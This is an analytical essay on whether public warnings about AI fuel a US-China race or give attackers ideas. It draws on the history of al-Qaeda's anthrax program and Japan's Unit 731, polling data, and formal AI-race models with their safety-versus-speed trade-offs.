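In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) examined the risks of an actual race between countries and, separately, of the story that they are racing. They worried that developers would cut corners on safety and governance, and that conflict would become more likely. They wrote the paper in 2017, months after China's plan appeared, and accepted that the rhetoric partly reflected real changes, such as China's ambitions and companies' competition for a small pool of researchers. They also looked for ways to describe the rush to build powerful AI that would encourage collaboration. Someone could adopt such a description without understating what AI can do.

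A false belief that countries are racing to build AI can start a real race. American officials who believe that China is racing will support a crash program. Chinese officials will see that program and conclude that they need one too. Werner (2024) noted in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* that describing AI as a contest between us and them wins government support at home but also gives China a reason to race.

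Ó hÉigeartaigh has since called the race for decisive strategic advantage a "dangerous fiction". He concluded that the story of China racing to superintelligence was "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes this conclusion and adds that lobbyists with special access to information have exaggerated foreign threats before, as with the supposed missile gap of the Cold War.

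Most of the evidence comes from Chinese government publications. The AI+ Initiative, the fullest statement of China's AI strategy, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. It mainly aims to spread AI through industry, to help the economy and deal with demographic problems. The five-year plan released in March 2026 mentions general AI only as something for which the country will "explore development paths". China's top economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. The government has also made no concerted effort to centralize computing power, which Transformer considers necessary for a serious state project to build AGI at scale.

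Chinese companies have also spent less. Zhipu AI, one of the leading developers, has raised around $2 billion, while Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI. Several prominent Chinese scientists doubt that larger language models will lead to AGI, and think AGI will need a body that can act in the physical world.

These facts make it hard to believe that China was racing to superintelligence when American officials first said so. They are less reassuring about the present, because a government would not announce a secret program in a five-year plan. Rendall and colleagues point out that the United States and China have not adopted the level of secrecy and technology controls seen in the nuclear arms race, but both are moving in that direction. Li (2026), in *US-China AI rivalry, part 2*, reported in July that Beijing was considering controls on model weights, training data and chip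 designs. Beijing proposed its list of 23 technologies three months later. The Transformer article draws on a paper that its author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh, so the article and the paper shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

### Whether countries would compete anyway

The chief executives of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. DeepSeek's chief has said that "money has never been the problem for us" and that the problem is the ban on advanced chips, in a remark quoted at a debate covered by IT Brief New Zealand. If so, modest spending by Chinese companies may partly reflect American chip controls rather than just a lack of interest.

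The technology also gives governments plenty of reasons to compete. An AI system that finds software flaws is useful to a military, whatever people say about superintelligence. *The Great AI Game*, published by the Austrian foreign policy institute oiip, argues that the contest between the United States and China really is "first-past-the-post", because so much depends on having the best models, computing power and researchers. If this is right, officials would eventually have worked it out from the products, and understating AI's capabilities could at most have delayed them.

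Others doubt that coming first would matter so much. A commentary from Australia's Lowy Institute argues that Chinese developers are close behind American ones and would probably reach superintelligence soon after them, just as the United States could not keep its monopoly on the atomic bomb. A lead that short would help only if the leader could use it immediately. This argument against racing doesn't require understating AI's power.

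Companies and lobbyists also cite competition with China to win support for the policies they want. "Attach the word China to anything and you can get it done," Samm Sacks told Transformer, calling this an open secret in Washington. OpenAI's comments on Trump's plan mentioned China more than 30 times and invoked it for every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data. Opponents of a 2024 California bill that would have required safety tests warned that it would let China take the lead. Anthropic has cited the race as a reason to keep chips from China, while Nvidia has argued that America wins by selling its technology to the world. An argument used to support opposite policies probably isn't what persuades people to adopt either of them. Companies would have kept using it even if every worried researcher had stayed quiet.

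The two countries would probably be competing over AI even if nobody had ever mentioned superintelligence. The promise that the winner will dominate permanently makes the competition more dangerous, because it makes coming second seem catastrophic rather than disappointing. People who spread that promise bear much more responsibility than people who only said that AI would be powerful.

### Whether the danger discourages racing

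Rendall and colleagues argue that countries shouldn't race to build something that nobody may be able to control, which is roughly what Yudkowsky and Soares argued about companies. They think a race risks defeat and war, as earlier arms races did, and also a loss of control that would make it irrelevant which country won.

Officials may race to build AI even if they are warned that it is dangerous. Suppose an official thinks that superhuman AI has a 30 percent chance of escaping control whoever builds it, and is sure that China will build it if the United States doesn't. If the United States stays out, the 30 percent risk remains, and China has a 70 percent chance of controlling the AI. Racing carries the same risk but gives the United States a chance to control the AI instead, so the official races. An official who feared Chinese dominance enough would race even if doing so raised the risk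 to 40 percent. The warning changes the decision only if the official thinks that China might also hold back, or that the AI is so likely to escape control that winning the race is worth little.

Watering down warnings about AI could encourage the race it was supposed to prevent. A researcher who privately puts the risk at 95 percent but says 30 percent to sound reasonable may leave officials thinking that the race is dangerous but worth winning.

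Another Lowy Institute commentary calls the resulting situation a "suicide region", in which Washington and Beijing both understand that the technology is unsafe but are more afraid of the other side getting it first. In a 2025 paper that Rendall and colleagues quote, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang similarly predicted that officials might tolerate "a double-digit risk of losing control" if the alternative were falling behind. Schmidt and Wang evidently understood the danger, but it hadn't deterred them from competing. Schmidt had chaired the 2021 commission, and Wang had taken out a full-page newspaper advertisement in January 2025 telling Trump that America must win the AI war.

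Aschenbrenner treated the danger of AI as a reason to race. He argued that a healthy lead would let the United States slow down at the critical moment to put extra work into safety, then set up an international safety regime from a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues object that he seemed to assume China wouldn't attack before the United States reached that position, and that Beijing would then either accept American terms or could be brought down with acceptable losses. He also assumed that the American government would care about safety once it was ahead, but they see little sign that the Trump administration does.

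There is also an argument for keeping quiet about AI's power. States have often gone to war to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. Policymakers who dismiss superintelligence as science fiction may neglect its dangers, but they are also less likely to bomb a rival's data centers over it. Persuading them that superintelligence is real, without persuading them that nobody could control it, might be worse than saying nothing.

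The warning can produce restraint on both sides only if it also convinces people in China. In *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, Wasil and Durgin (2024) collected public statements by leading technical and policy figures and found that experts in both countries worried about AGI, intelligence explosions and AI escaping human control. The worry doesn't seem to have spread far. Asked about the likeliest causes of human extinction, elite Chinese students in the Jamestown Foundation's *Survey* ranked misaligned AI last, behind nuclear war, natural disasters, climate change and pandemics.

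### Surveys and experiments

A few researchers have tested how Americans respond to messages like these. Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, reported a survey of American attitudes, and the chapter on China, published as the Center for the Governance of AI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, includes an experiment. Everyone first read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race between the two countries was beginning. A control group read nothing else. The remaining participants each read one of these short news articles:

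- An article saying that the United States should invest heavily to stay ahead of China, with a quote from a National Security Council official.
- An article warning that an arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, with a quote from Elon Musk.
- An article with the same warning about war, but with a quote from Stephen Hawking about using AI for the good of all people.

Participants then rated how much they agreed with investing more in military AI even if this made the arms race worse, and with cooperating with China even if the United States lost some of its advantages. On average they weakly agreed with both policies, and their views of the two were almost uncorrelated (-0.05). Only the article quoting Musk had a clear effect, reducing agreement with military investment by 27 percent.

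This result is mildly encouraging for people who want to talk about danger, and the call to stay ahead of China had little effect on opinions. But even the control group had just read that a race was beginning, so the experiment can't measure the effect of that news. The danger in the articles was war, which is much more familiar than losing control of AI. The Hawking article gave the same warning but didn't have the same effect, so the result looks fragile.

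*Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates* describes an experiment on how people react to the threat of a rival's superintelligence. The 42 participants came from a Telegram channel for readers of LessWrong, a forum where people often discuss AI risk. About half of them imagined being the US president and learning that a Chinese AI was rapidly improving itself and would soon control China's military, then decided whether to order a strike. Everyone then estimated the chances of various kinds of cooperation over the next century. People who had read the scenario gave higher estimates, for example 19 percent instead of 13 percent for a robust pause in AI development by both countries. But 38 percent of them, or about eight people, had authorized the strike. The sample is far too small to settle anything, and people who think cooperation is more likely don't necessarily support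 it.

Public support for competing on AI seems to depend more on news about a rival than on news about AI. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) reports a 2025 Gallup poll of 3,128 adults in which 39 percent supported developing AI-enabled weapons, rising to 53 percent if another country was building them. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports that 72 percent of 2,000 Americans surveyed rated the importance of US leadership in AI at least 6 out of 10. People more familiar with AI cared more about American leadership but were no more worried about China leading. RAND interprets this to mean that familiarity makes people want the technology's benefits, while worry about China comes from general views of China.

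When pollsters make people choose between AI safety and racing China, people tend to choose safety. Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reported that most of the 2,702 registered voters in an April 2026 poll preferred stricter AI rules even if China might take the lead. In a 2024 poll covered by TIME, 50 percent of voters wanted the United States to use its advantage to stop any country from building a powerful AI system by enforcing safety restrictions and testing. Only 23 percent wanted to build powerful AI as fast as possible to gain a decisive advantage over China. However, the group behind the 2024 poll campaigns for caution, and the option it favored assumed that the United States could make other countries comply. That made the choice much easier than the one officials face.

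Many Americans are also wrong about who is ahead. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) found that 36 percent of the 3,488 adults surveyed in June 2026 thought China was more advanced in AI, while only 12 percent thought the United States was. Zhang and Dafoe warned years earlier that exaggerating China's abilities could worsen tensions between the two countries. People who want to calm the race could correct this mistake without playing down AI.

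## Whether warnings give terrorists and states the idea

A warning about a weapon can reach someone who would like to have one. The best evidence that this has happened is a private message from Ayman al-Zawahiri, Osama bin Laden's deputy in al-Qaeda, dated April 15, 1999. Al-Zawahiri had read most of a book on biological and chemical weapons and was reporting on it to Muhammad Atif, who ran the group's military committee. He wrote that the enemy had been thinking about these weapons since before the First World War, but that "we only became aware of them when the enemy drew our attention to them". He explained that the enemy had done this by repeatedly worrying that the weapons were simple to make from easily available materials. He and Atif started a weapons program the following month.

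Alan Cullison, a Wall Street Journal reporter, found the message on a computer he bought in Kabul after the American-led invasion. The seller said it had come from Atif's office. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting Al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program* quotes the message at length. Al-Zawahiri had no outside audience to impress, so he probably meant what he wrote. But he was also trying to interest a colleague in a project, and the enemy's apparent fear helped his case.

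### Leitenberg's self-fulfilling prophecy

In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of Bioterrorism*, Milton Leitenberg (2009) concluded from this message that overheated American talk about bioterrorism had provoked al-Qaeda's program. In *Assessing the Biological Weapons and Bioterrorism Threat*, Leitenberg (2005) had traced al-Zawahiri's remark to a television appearance in November 1997 by William Cohen, the US Secretary of Defense. Cohen held up a five-pound bag of sugar and said that the same amount of anthrax, spread over Washington, would kill half the population. The Combating Terrorism Center treats this connection as only a possibility, although a photograph of Cohen with the sugar was allegedly found in Afghanistan.

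Leitenberg wrote that if terrorists did carry out a successful biological attack in the coming decades, much of the blame would belong to the "incessant scaremongering" that had taught them how useful these weapons might be. After letters containing anthrax killed five Americans in 2001, the US government authorized $57 billion for defense against biological weapons. Leitenberg thought this money kept the warnings going, because it gave the agencies, research institutes and contractors it supported a reason to continue them.

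### Did the warnings cause al-Qaeda's program?

Al-Qaeda wanted weapons of mass destruction before Cohen went on television. The structure it set up in the early 1990s included a committee for them. Harmouch (2025), in *Al-Qaeda and WMD Terrorism*, reports that the group paid $1.5 million for uranium in Sudan in the 1990s. Peter Bergen, a terrorism specialist writing in West Point's CTC Sentinel (2026), thinks it very likely bought just radioactive waste.

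George Tenet, who ran the CIA at the time, gave a rival explanation, writing that al-Qaeda became interested after the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995. Tenet and al-Zawahiri could both be right. A group that already wanted to kill many people may have learned from Aum that an unusual weapon was possible, and from American officials that biological ones were especially frightening. In that case, the warnings had more influence on which weapon al-Qaeda tried to make, and perhaps when, than on whether it wanted one.

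Aum, by comparison, was a determined group with scientists, and it took up biological weapons without much help from warnings. It tried to produce two biological agents between 1990 and 1993, before the years when American officials talked about bioterrorism most freely.

If warnings strongly attracted terrorists, more groups should have started biological programs after 2001, when the warnings became far louder. By 2009, Leitenberg had found no public sign that any other international terrorist group had done so. This counts against his argument but doesn't refute it, since American forces and intelligence agencies spent those years hunting the people most likely to try. Some groups did use chemical weapons. Al-Qaeda in Iraq used crude chlorine bombs in 2006 and 2007, and its successor, the Islamic State, later made weak mustard gas. Chlorine was widely available in the region for treating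 water, which probably influenced the choice of chlorine more than warnings from officials in Washington did.

### Why the program failed

Al-Qaeda's anthrax program began with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000. Its first scientist, a Pakistani microbiologist named Abdur Rauf Ahmed, collected journal articles and visited a laboratory in Europe, but he could not get a dangerous strain of anthrax and complained that he was short of money. Al-Zawahiri dismissed him in 2000. Ahmed's successor, Yazid Sufaat, had a bachelor's degree and was working in Kandahar when the United States invaded in 2001. Malaysian police arrested him that December.

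Researchers disagree about how close the group came. A presidential commission concluded in 2005 that the program was more advanced than analysts had assumed. It cited intelligence that al-Qaeda had isolated the agent it wanted, but acknowledged doubts about the reliability of that intelligence. Harmouch accepts that the group obtained anthrax strains and argues that American pressure, rather than a lack of skill, stopped it. Leitenberg doubts the commission's finding because the declassified papers describe plans, shopping lists and a failure to get the strain. His reading seems better supported. But the invasion did end the program, and nobody can say what Sufaat would have achieved with more time.

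The failure also makes the warnings look worse in one respect, because officials were wrong to keep saying that biological weapons were easy to make. Al-Zawahiri repeated the claim to Atif, though he doesn't seem to have entirely believed it, since he advised in the same message that "looking for a specialist is the fastest, safest, and cheapest way". An accurate warning would have added that Aum, which had scientists and hundreds of millions of dollars, had tried for years and failed. Al-Zawahiri might then have found the idea less appealing.

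Al-Qaeda's case therefore supports accuracy more than silence. Leitenberg objected to exaggeration, but he wrote at length about what terrorists had tried and why it had gone wrong. He was still careful about details, and when he criticized a scientific paper on anthrax for publishing too much, he left out the citation so that readers couldn't find it.

### Japan and the Geneva Protocol

The other well-known example is the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which banned the use of chemical and bacteriological weapons in war. Lewis and colleagues state as a fact that Japan learned from this public repudiation that Western powers thought biological weapons were useful, and that this inspired Japan to develop its own.

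Historians support this less firmly. An army doctor, Ishii Shiro, largely created the Japanese program. Tsuneishi (2005), in *Unit 731 and the Japanese Imperial Army's Biological Warfare Program*, writes only that "it is said" that the signing of the Protocol first convinced Ishii. Sheldon Harris's history of the program, as reviewed in the London Review of Books' *Factories of Death*, says Ishii began lobbying for biological warfare after he read a report on it in 1925. Both accounts describe what inspired Ishii, but neither explains why the army agreed, which took years. He became a professor at the army's medical school in 1930 and got his weapons laboratory in 1932, after spending two years studying American and European research facilities.

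Ishii could have found the idea elsewhere. Germany had already run a campaign of biological sabotage during the First World War, according to a history of biological warfare from NDU Press. Ishii also needed to persuade skeptical generals, and the great powers' decision to ban biological weapons could have helped him argue for funding, whether or not it was what convinced him.

If the Protocol did give Ishii the idea, it led to a program that killed many people even though its weapons disappointed the army. By the end of 1939 his network had a staff of 10,045. The deadliest of its first attacks on Chinese cities killed 106 people in Ningbo, which Tsuneishi considers a military failure given the risks the bombers took. In 1941 Ishii admitted to a superior that deliberately spreading disease was "not as easy as some people think". The next year his weapons made more than 10,000 Japanese soldiers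 ill and killed over 1,700 of them, and the general staff lost all confidence in the weapons. Specialists widely accept that Ishii's people also killed about 3,000 prisoners at their main experimental site.

The harm also has to be weighed against what the ban achieved. Zanders (2025), in *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*, notes that the treaty did not restrict acquiring or stockpiling these weapons. It drew attention to them while leaving countries free to build them, which was about the worst combination if attention was the danger. Yet by making such warfare illegitimate, it laid the foundations for the later treaties that banned the weapons completely. Diplomats could hardly have negotiated those treaties without discussing the weapons.

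### Who tries and who succeeds

If Lewis and colleagues are right that publicity matters most when there are many unsophisticated attackers, the people it tempts are also the least able to carry out an attack.

Governments are the most capable attackers, and public warnings don't seem to have led many of them to develop biological weapons. American officials warned from the late 1980s that more and more countries were doing so, and by 2001 they counted 13. By 2008 the count was down to six. Leitenberg thinks the earlier estimates were too high and the real number had stayed roughly flat.

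The FBI concluded that the 2001 anthrax letters also came from an expert, Bruce Ivins, who had worked for 27 years at the Army's infectious disease institute. Ivins would have known that anthrax was dangerous without hearing it from a politician. He had the training, strains and laboratory that al-Qaeda lacked, which made his attack the exception among a long series of failures.

Amateurs have behaved differently. Bergen's article in CTC Sentinel describes militants in Britain in 2003, Germany in 2018 and India in 2025 who hoped to use ricin, a poison made from castor beans. None managed to deploy it. Ricin's fame probably helps explain why amateurs keep trying it even though it rarely works for them, and officials have added to that fame. In the British case, according to Leitenberg, government scientists established within two days that there was no ricin in the suspects' apartment, but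 a colleague mistakenly told the police and the press that there was. The supposed discovery later appeared in a report to the UN Security Council.

So warnings seem to have had more effect on who tries than on who succeeds. This can even make people safer for a while, because a would-be attacker who gives up on guns to experiment with castor beans is probably less dangerous. Omar Mateen, who had no training from any terrorist group, killed 49 people with guns in Orlando in 2016, about ten times as many as Ivins killed with anthrax.

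That stops being true if the harder weapon becomes easier to make. The expected number of successful attacks is the number of attempts times each one's chance of success. Suppose, with invented figures, that publicity doubles the attempts in a decade from 10 to 20. If each attempt has a one in a thousand chance of succeeding, the publicity adds an expected 0.01 successful attacks per decade, or one every thousand years. If new technology raises that chance to one in twenty, the same publicity adds half an attack per decade.

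### What the defensive spending bought

A warning is worth some risk if it leads people to protect themselves. Leitenberg thinks the $57 billion bought little. The government had not thoroughly assessed the threat before it started spending. It put about $1 billion into vaccines and drugs against anthrax alone, while the country ran short of ordinary vaccines and influenza killed around 36,000 Americans a year.

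Despite the alarm, the government also failed to take some cheap and obvious precautions. Between 1999 and 2003, the Defense Department sold surplus laboratory equipment, including hundreds of incubators and centrifuges, for about a tenth of what it had cost. The sales began while Cohen was still in charge of the department. Leitenberg, citing a congressional audit, writes that middlemen resold some of the equipment abroad.

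Leitenberg's comparison is a little unfair, since money spent preventing a rare catastrophe will look wasted in any year without one. Harmouch, by contrast, attributes the absence of an attack to the intelligence services, which broke up laboratories and plots and captured or killed the specialists. But the September 11 attacks prompted that campaign, not speeches about anthrax. Before the attacks, the CIA had repeatedly sent officials classified warnings about al-Qaeda, and leading members of the Bush administration discounted the warnings because they were more worried about hostile states.

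Fear of terrorists with weapons of mass destruction then contributed to a much larger mistake, the invasion of Iraq. The United States invaded partly because officials believed that Saddam Hussein had such weapons, which he did not, and might give them to al-Qaeda. According to Bergen, the invasion and the civil war killed some 200,000 Iraqi civilians and 4,418 American service members, and the war brought former members of Saddam's regime together with the jihadists who set off the chlorine bombs. The war did by far the most harm of anything in this history, and it resulted from how governments reacted to the danger, not from terrorists learning of it.

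Fear also gives terrorists a reason to bluff, because the more the public fears a weapon, the more a group can gain by claiming to have it. In November 2001, bin Laden told a Pakistani journalist that al-Qaeda had chemical and nuclear weapons as a deterrent. The nuclear claim was almost certainly false. According to Harmouch, the group's current leader, Saif al-Adel, wrote in 2023 that the terror such weapons cause is itself a deterrent.

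### What attackers seem to learn about AI

In June 2026, AI executives Demis Hassabis and Sam Altman publicly warned that some AI systems had become better than PhD virologists at answering specialized questions about lab work. Bergen, who scorns the earlier hype about terrorists and weapons of mass destruction, takes this warning seriously in CTC Sentinel, partly because it comes from industry leaders rather than politicians.

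Hassabis and Altman's warning would also tell attackers about help with the kind of work at which earlier attackers failed, whereas Cohen described a weapon that al-Qaeda couldn't make. Lewis and colleagues note that information is especially hazardous when it can substitute for something an attacker lacks, and that the hardest part of a project may be knowing how to carry out a technique in practice. If chatbots can supply some of that knowledge, an unsophisticated person who hears about it has learned something more useful than al-Zawahiri did.

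The available evidence suggests that attackers mostly learn about AI from each other and from using it, rather than from public warnings. Antonia Juelich, a Cambridge researcher, interviewed 27 former members of the Nigerian group Boko Haram for a study published in July 2026. They had used AI to plan attacks and design explosives, and members of the Islamic State had come to train them in person. None of it involved weapons of mass destruction. In *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, Juelich (2026) writes that the group has since built AI into both combat and daily life.

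More capable attackers also seem to treat AI as an ordinary tool. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that people in Yemen were using its programming assistant, Claude Code, to develop missiles (Elgan, 2026, *Rogue actors are already creating bioweapons using AI*). Elgan, a technology writer, believes they are the Houthis, the armed movement backed by Iran. Engineers everywhere use Claude Code, so the missile developers would probably have tried it whatever Anthropic had said about its dangers. ICCT's *"Tell me how to make a bomb" Terrorist use of conversational AI* describes a far less capable suspect, a teenager arrested in August who, Montreal police allege, may have used AI to plan a school attack.

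This fits what terrorism researchers expected. In a May 2026 article for CTC Sentinel, Andrew Glazzard and two colleagues found limited evidence that generative AI fundamentally changes terrorism, though it can make some activities cheaper and easier. Terrorists like technology that is accessible and reliable. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, Subrahmanian (2026) similarly expects AI to lower barriers to propaganda, recruitment and planning without transforming terrorism overnight. Extremists adopted social media in the same way. Broekaert and Clarke point out that they had been recruiting there for years before the platforms hired people to stop them.

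Publicizing safety test results may be riskier than publicizing general warnings, because attackers may conclude from the results that asking a model is worthwhile. The nonprofit Tech Against Terrorism questioned 27 AI models about weapons of mass destruction. Fifteen gave information beyond what was publicly available, and a third of the models gave what the testers considered real assistance with planning or making a weapon for a mass-casualty attack. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* told a much wider audience that three in five models had failed the group's terrorism safety test. But anyone with a phone can find out whether a chatbot will answer a question by asking it, whereas al-Qaeda had no quick way to check what Cohen said. Developers can also fix a failure once they know about it.

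This evidence doesn't rule out an effect from warnings. A company can see what a user types but usually not what made the user think of it, and 27 former fighters from one group don't represent isolated individuals elsewhere. Nobody seems to have found an AI equivalent of al-Zawahiri's message, but one could exist, since his came to light only because a reporter happened to buy the computer that held it.

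For now, warnings about AI probably give few attackers an idea they would not have had anyway. Al-Qaeda has already written about how COVID-19 ruined economies and pinned down armies, so it doesn't need Altman to tell it that disease is a powerful weapon. Warnings are most likely to influence isolated amateurs who would otherwise never have considered biological weapons, and so far such amateurs have nearly always failed. If AI models start to make up for what those amateurs lack, giving the same warning will become more dangerous, but governments and laboratories will also have more reason to hear it.

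## When knowing a rival's progress makes a race more dangerous

Unlike most terrorists, rival developers and governments have the means to act on what they hear about AI, and what they learn about each other's progress may change how careful they are. A developer that learns a competitor is close behind may skip safety work to stay ahead, while one that learns it is too far behind to catch up may give up. Keeping quiet about progress makes a race safer only if the news would have made competitors more reckless, and a few formal models help show when it would.

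### A race in which caution costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the simplest model. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works. If the AI doesn't work, everyone suffers a disaster.

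A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely, 1 minus its enmity if a rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster. At an enmity of 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and at 1, it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster. Each team chooses the safety level that serves it best, given what the others are doing.

The table applies their formulas to two teams and shows how the chance of disaster depends on what the teams know. Dropping all precautions adds one point to a team's score, so a larger μ means ability matters more relative to cutting corners.

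| Enmity | μ | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

When enmity is at its maximum and ability matters a lot, teams that know each other's capabilities are more likely to cause a disaster. If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take the big risks, and a weak team can win only if its rival is weak too. If every team's capability is known to all, strong teams also take big risks whenever they are close in capability, which happens more often than both teams being weak. Armstrong and colleagues called this "the curse of too much information".

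More information doesn't always make a race more dangerous. In the third row, where enmity is milder and the teams differ little in ability, the race is safer when every team knows everything than when each team knows only about itself.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams are safest when they know nothing about any team's progress, including their own, because they can't tell whether cutting corners would help. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research in 2013 was close to this situation, since teams knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be or which approach would work. A convincing claim that some approach works would have ended this ignorance for every team at once, so the model gives some support to the worry about broad capability claims. That support is weaker now because developers with working products already know a lot about what works.

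The model also gives some support to the worry that such claims attract new developers. With an enmity of 1, a μ of 2 and full knowledge, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 42 to 67 percent.

### Adding luck

Armstrong and colleagues assumed that the team with the best score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allowed for luck. They modeled two countries racing to build a dangerous military technology, such as advanced AI or a new biological weapon. Each country has a capability x and chooses a safety level s, which leaves it with a performance of k = x − s. The chance that country 1 wins is

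exp(m·k₁) / (exp(m·k₁) + exp(m·k₂))

where exp(z) means about 2.718 raised to the power z. The number m is the decisiveness of the race, or how strongly a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. A country with a lead of 0.1 has a 52 percent chance of winning if m is 1, 65 percent if m is 6 and 88 percent if m is 20. If m is 0, the race is a coin toss, and if m is infinite, the better performer always wins, as in the older model.

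The payoffs are the same as before, with η standing for enmity:

country 1's expected payoff = s₁ × (chance that 1 wins) + (1 − η) × s₂ × (chance that 2 wins)

Cutting safety therefore helps a country win but makes winning worth less. How much it helps depends on m. If a little extra performance barely changes the odds, neither country has much reason to take risks. When countries don't know their rival's capability, Emery-Xu and colleagues proved that a more decisive race is always more dangerous, unless there is no risk to begin with. When capabilities are public, they could prove only that an extremely decisive race is more dangerous than one that depends almost entirely on luck.

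They used the atomic bomb to illustrate how decisiveness can rise. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons. Nobody could tell how much closer to a bomb another year of effort would bring them, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the uncertainty had shrunk enough for the United States to forecast accurately when it would have a bomb. It then spent heavily, and it went ahead with the first test even though the physicist Edward Teller and some colleagues still worried about igniting the atmosphere, which their calculations suggested was very unlikely.

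### The two effects of disclosure

In this model, too, revealing capabilities can make a race more or less dangerous, depending on how close the countries are. Countries that learn they are close cut back on safety, because a small sacrifice might decide the race. If they learn they are far apart, they compete less intensely, because the leader can be careful without losing its lead and the laggard has little hope of catching up.

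Decisiveness determines which effect is larger. Emery-Xu and colleagues plotted the risk of disaster for a μ of 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9. In their plot, disaster is less likely if capabilities are public than if each country knows only its own, until decisiveness reaches about 6, above which it is more likely. They also proved that the risk is never greater when countries know nobody's capability, including their own, than when each knows only its own.

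Public knowledge becomes safer as m falls because close rivals quickly change their behavior. They were cutting corners only because a tiny advantage could win the race, and they have much less reason to do so when luck matters more. A country that can't see its rival's progress expects a bigger gap on average, so a small drop in m changes its chances of winning less and it adjusts more slowly.

The crossing point at 6 shouldn't carry much weight, because decisiveness has no natural units and nobody knows its value for AI. At these settings, the disadvantage of public knowledge doesn't keep growing as decisiveness rises. In a race that the better performer always wins, Armstrong's formulas give a risk of about 49 percent whether or not the two countries know each other's capabilities. The risk is 20 percent if the countries don't know even their own capabilities. So what countries know about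 themselves matters much more here than what they know about each other, and a developer can't do much to limit that self-knowledge by keeping quiet.

### How a gap makes the leader careful

Suppose that the better performer always wins, both capabilities are public, and the leader chooses safety s. If the laggard lets the leader win, its payoff is (1 − η) × s. If it wins, its payoff is its own safety level. So it has no reason to cut its safety below (1 − η) × s, because winning would then be worth less than losing.

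The leader can work this out as well, and it takes as much care as it can while still staying ahead. If the laggard is behind by some gap in capability, the leader can hold it off as long as η × s is no larger than the gap. This gives

leader's safety = min(1, gap / η)

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) starts from the same rule. With an enmity of 0.9 and a gap of 0.45, the leader's safety is 0.5, so the race ends in disaster half the time. The laggard has chosen a safety of 0.05, which brings it almost level with the leader in performance, but the leader narrowly wins. A gap of 0.9 raises the leader's safety to 1, which removes the danger. If the gap is only 0.09, the leader's safety falls to 0.1 and the chance of disaster rises to 90 percent.

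A developer with a very large lead would therefore make the race safer by proving it, and one with a small lead would do better to keep quiet. This advice is hard for AI companies to apply because they often don't know how large their lead is. It also assumes that a developer who is far behind accepts its position. In an early version of Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), which models a race that unfolds over time, a larger gap lowers the risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues. Bitter enemies who learn that they are far behind may become desperate, so telling them the truth could be a mistake.

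### What danger claims change

These models are mainly about capability, but claims about danger can affect enmity. Suppose a government values winning at 100, a safe victory by its rival at 10 and a disaster at 0. The difference between winning and losing to the rival is 90 of the 100 points between winning and disaster, so the government's enmity is 0.9. If someone persuades it that a disaster would mean human extinction, it might lower the value of a disaster to −100. The difference is then 90 points out of 200, so its enmity falls to 0.45. If both governments come to think this way, a leader with a gap of 0.45 will raise its safety from 0.5 to 1.

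Persuading the government that is behind matters more, since the leader takes risks only because the laggard is willing to. An American warning would probably have this effect only if people in Beijing believed it. Emery-Xu and colleagues similarly proved that the expected safety of a race never falls when the average loss from a disaster rises. They were thinking of regime types, and assumed that democracies care more about avoiding disasters. A democracy also takes more risks when racing against an autocracy than against another democracy.

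Some capability claims can also raise enmity. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that enmity can be high because two countries are old rivals or because the technology would give the winner so much power. Countries have little reason to take terrible risks to be first with a slightly better tank, but the promise of permanent dominance raises enmity even between countries that used to get along.

Claims that progress is certain can also raise governments' estimates of decisiveness, and governments act on those estimates. Emery-Xu and colleagues warned against hype for this reason, citing the excitement about language models at a time when surveyed experts thought human-level AI was decades away. The example is less convincing now, but exaggerated certainty would have the same effect whenever it occurred.

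The models therefore give a reason to be careful with claims about how much the winner will gain and how close the race is, but to speak clearly about how bad a disaster would be. People who want to avoid a race may be making a mistake if they tone down the danger instead of those claims.

Enmity can also fall without anyone changing what they say. Bova and colleagues studied a pledge by developers to give away part of any enormous profits from AI. If every developer pledged half of those profits, and valued donated money as much as money it kept, enmity would fall by half.

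### Four races from history

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrated the model with four historical cases, which they sorted by whether the laggard was close to a capable leader and whether capabilities were public.

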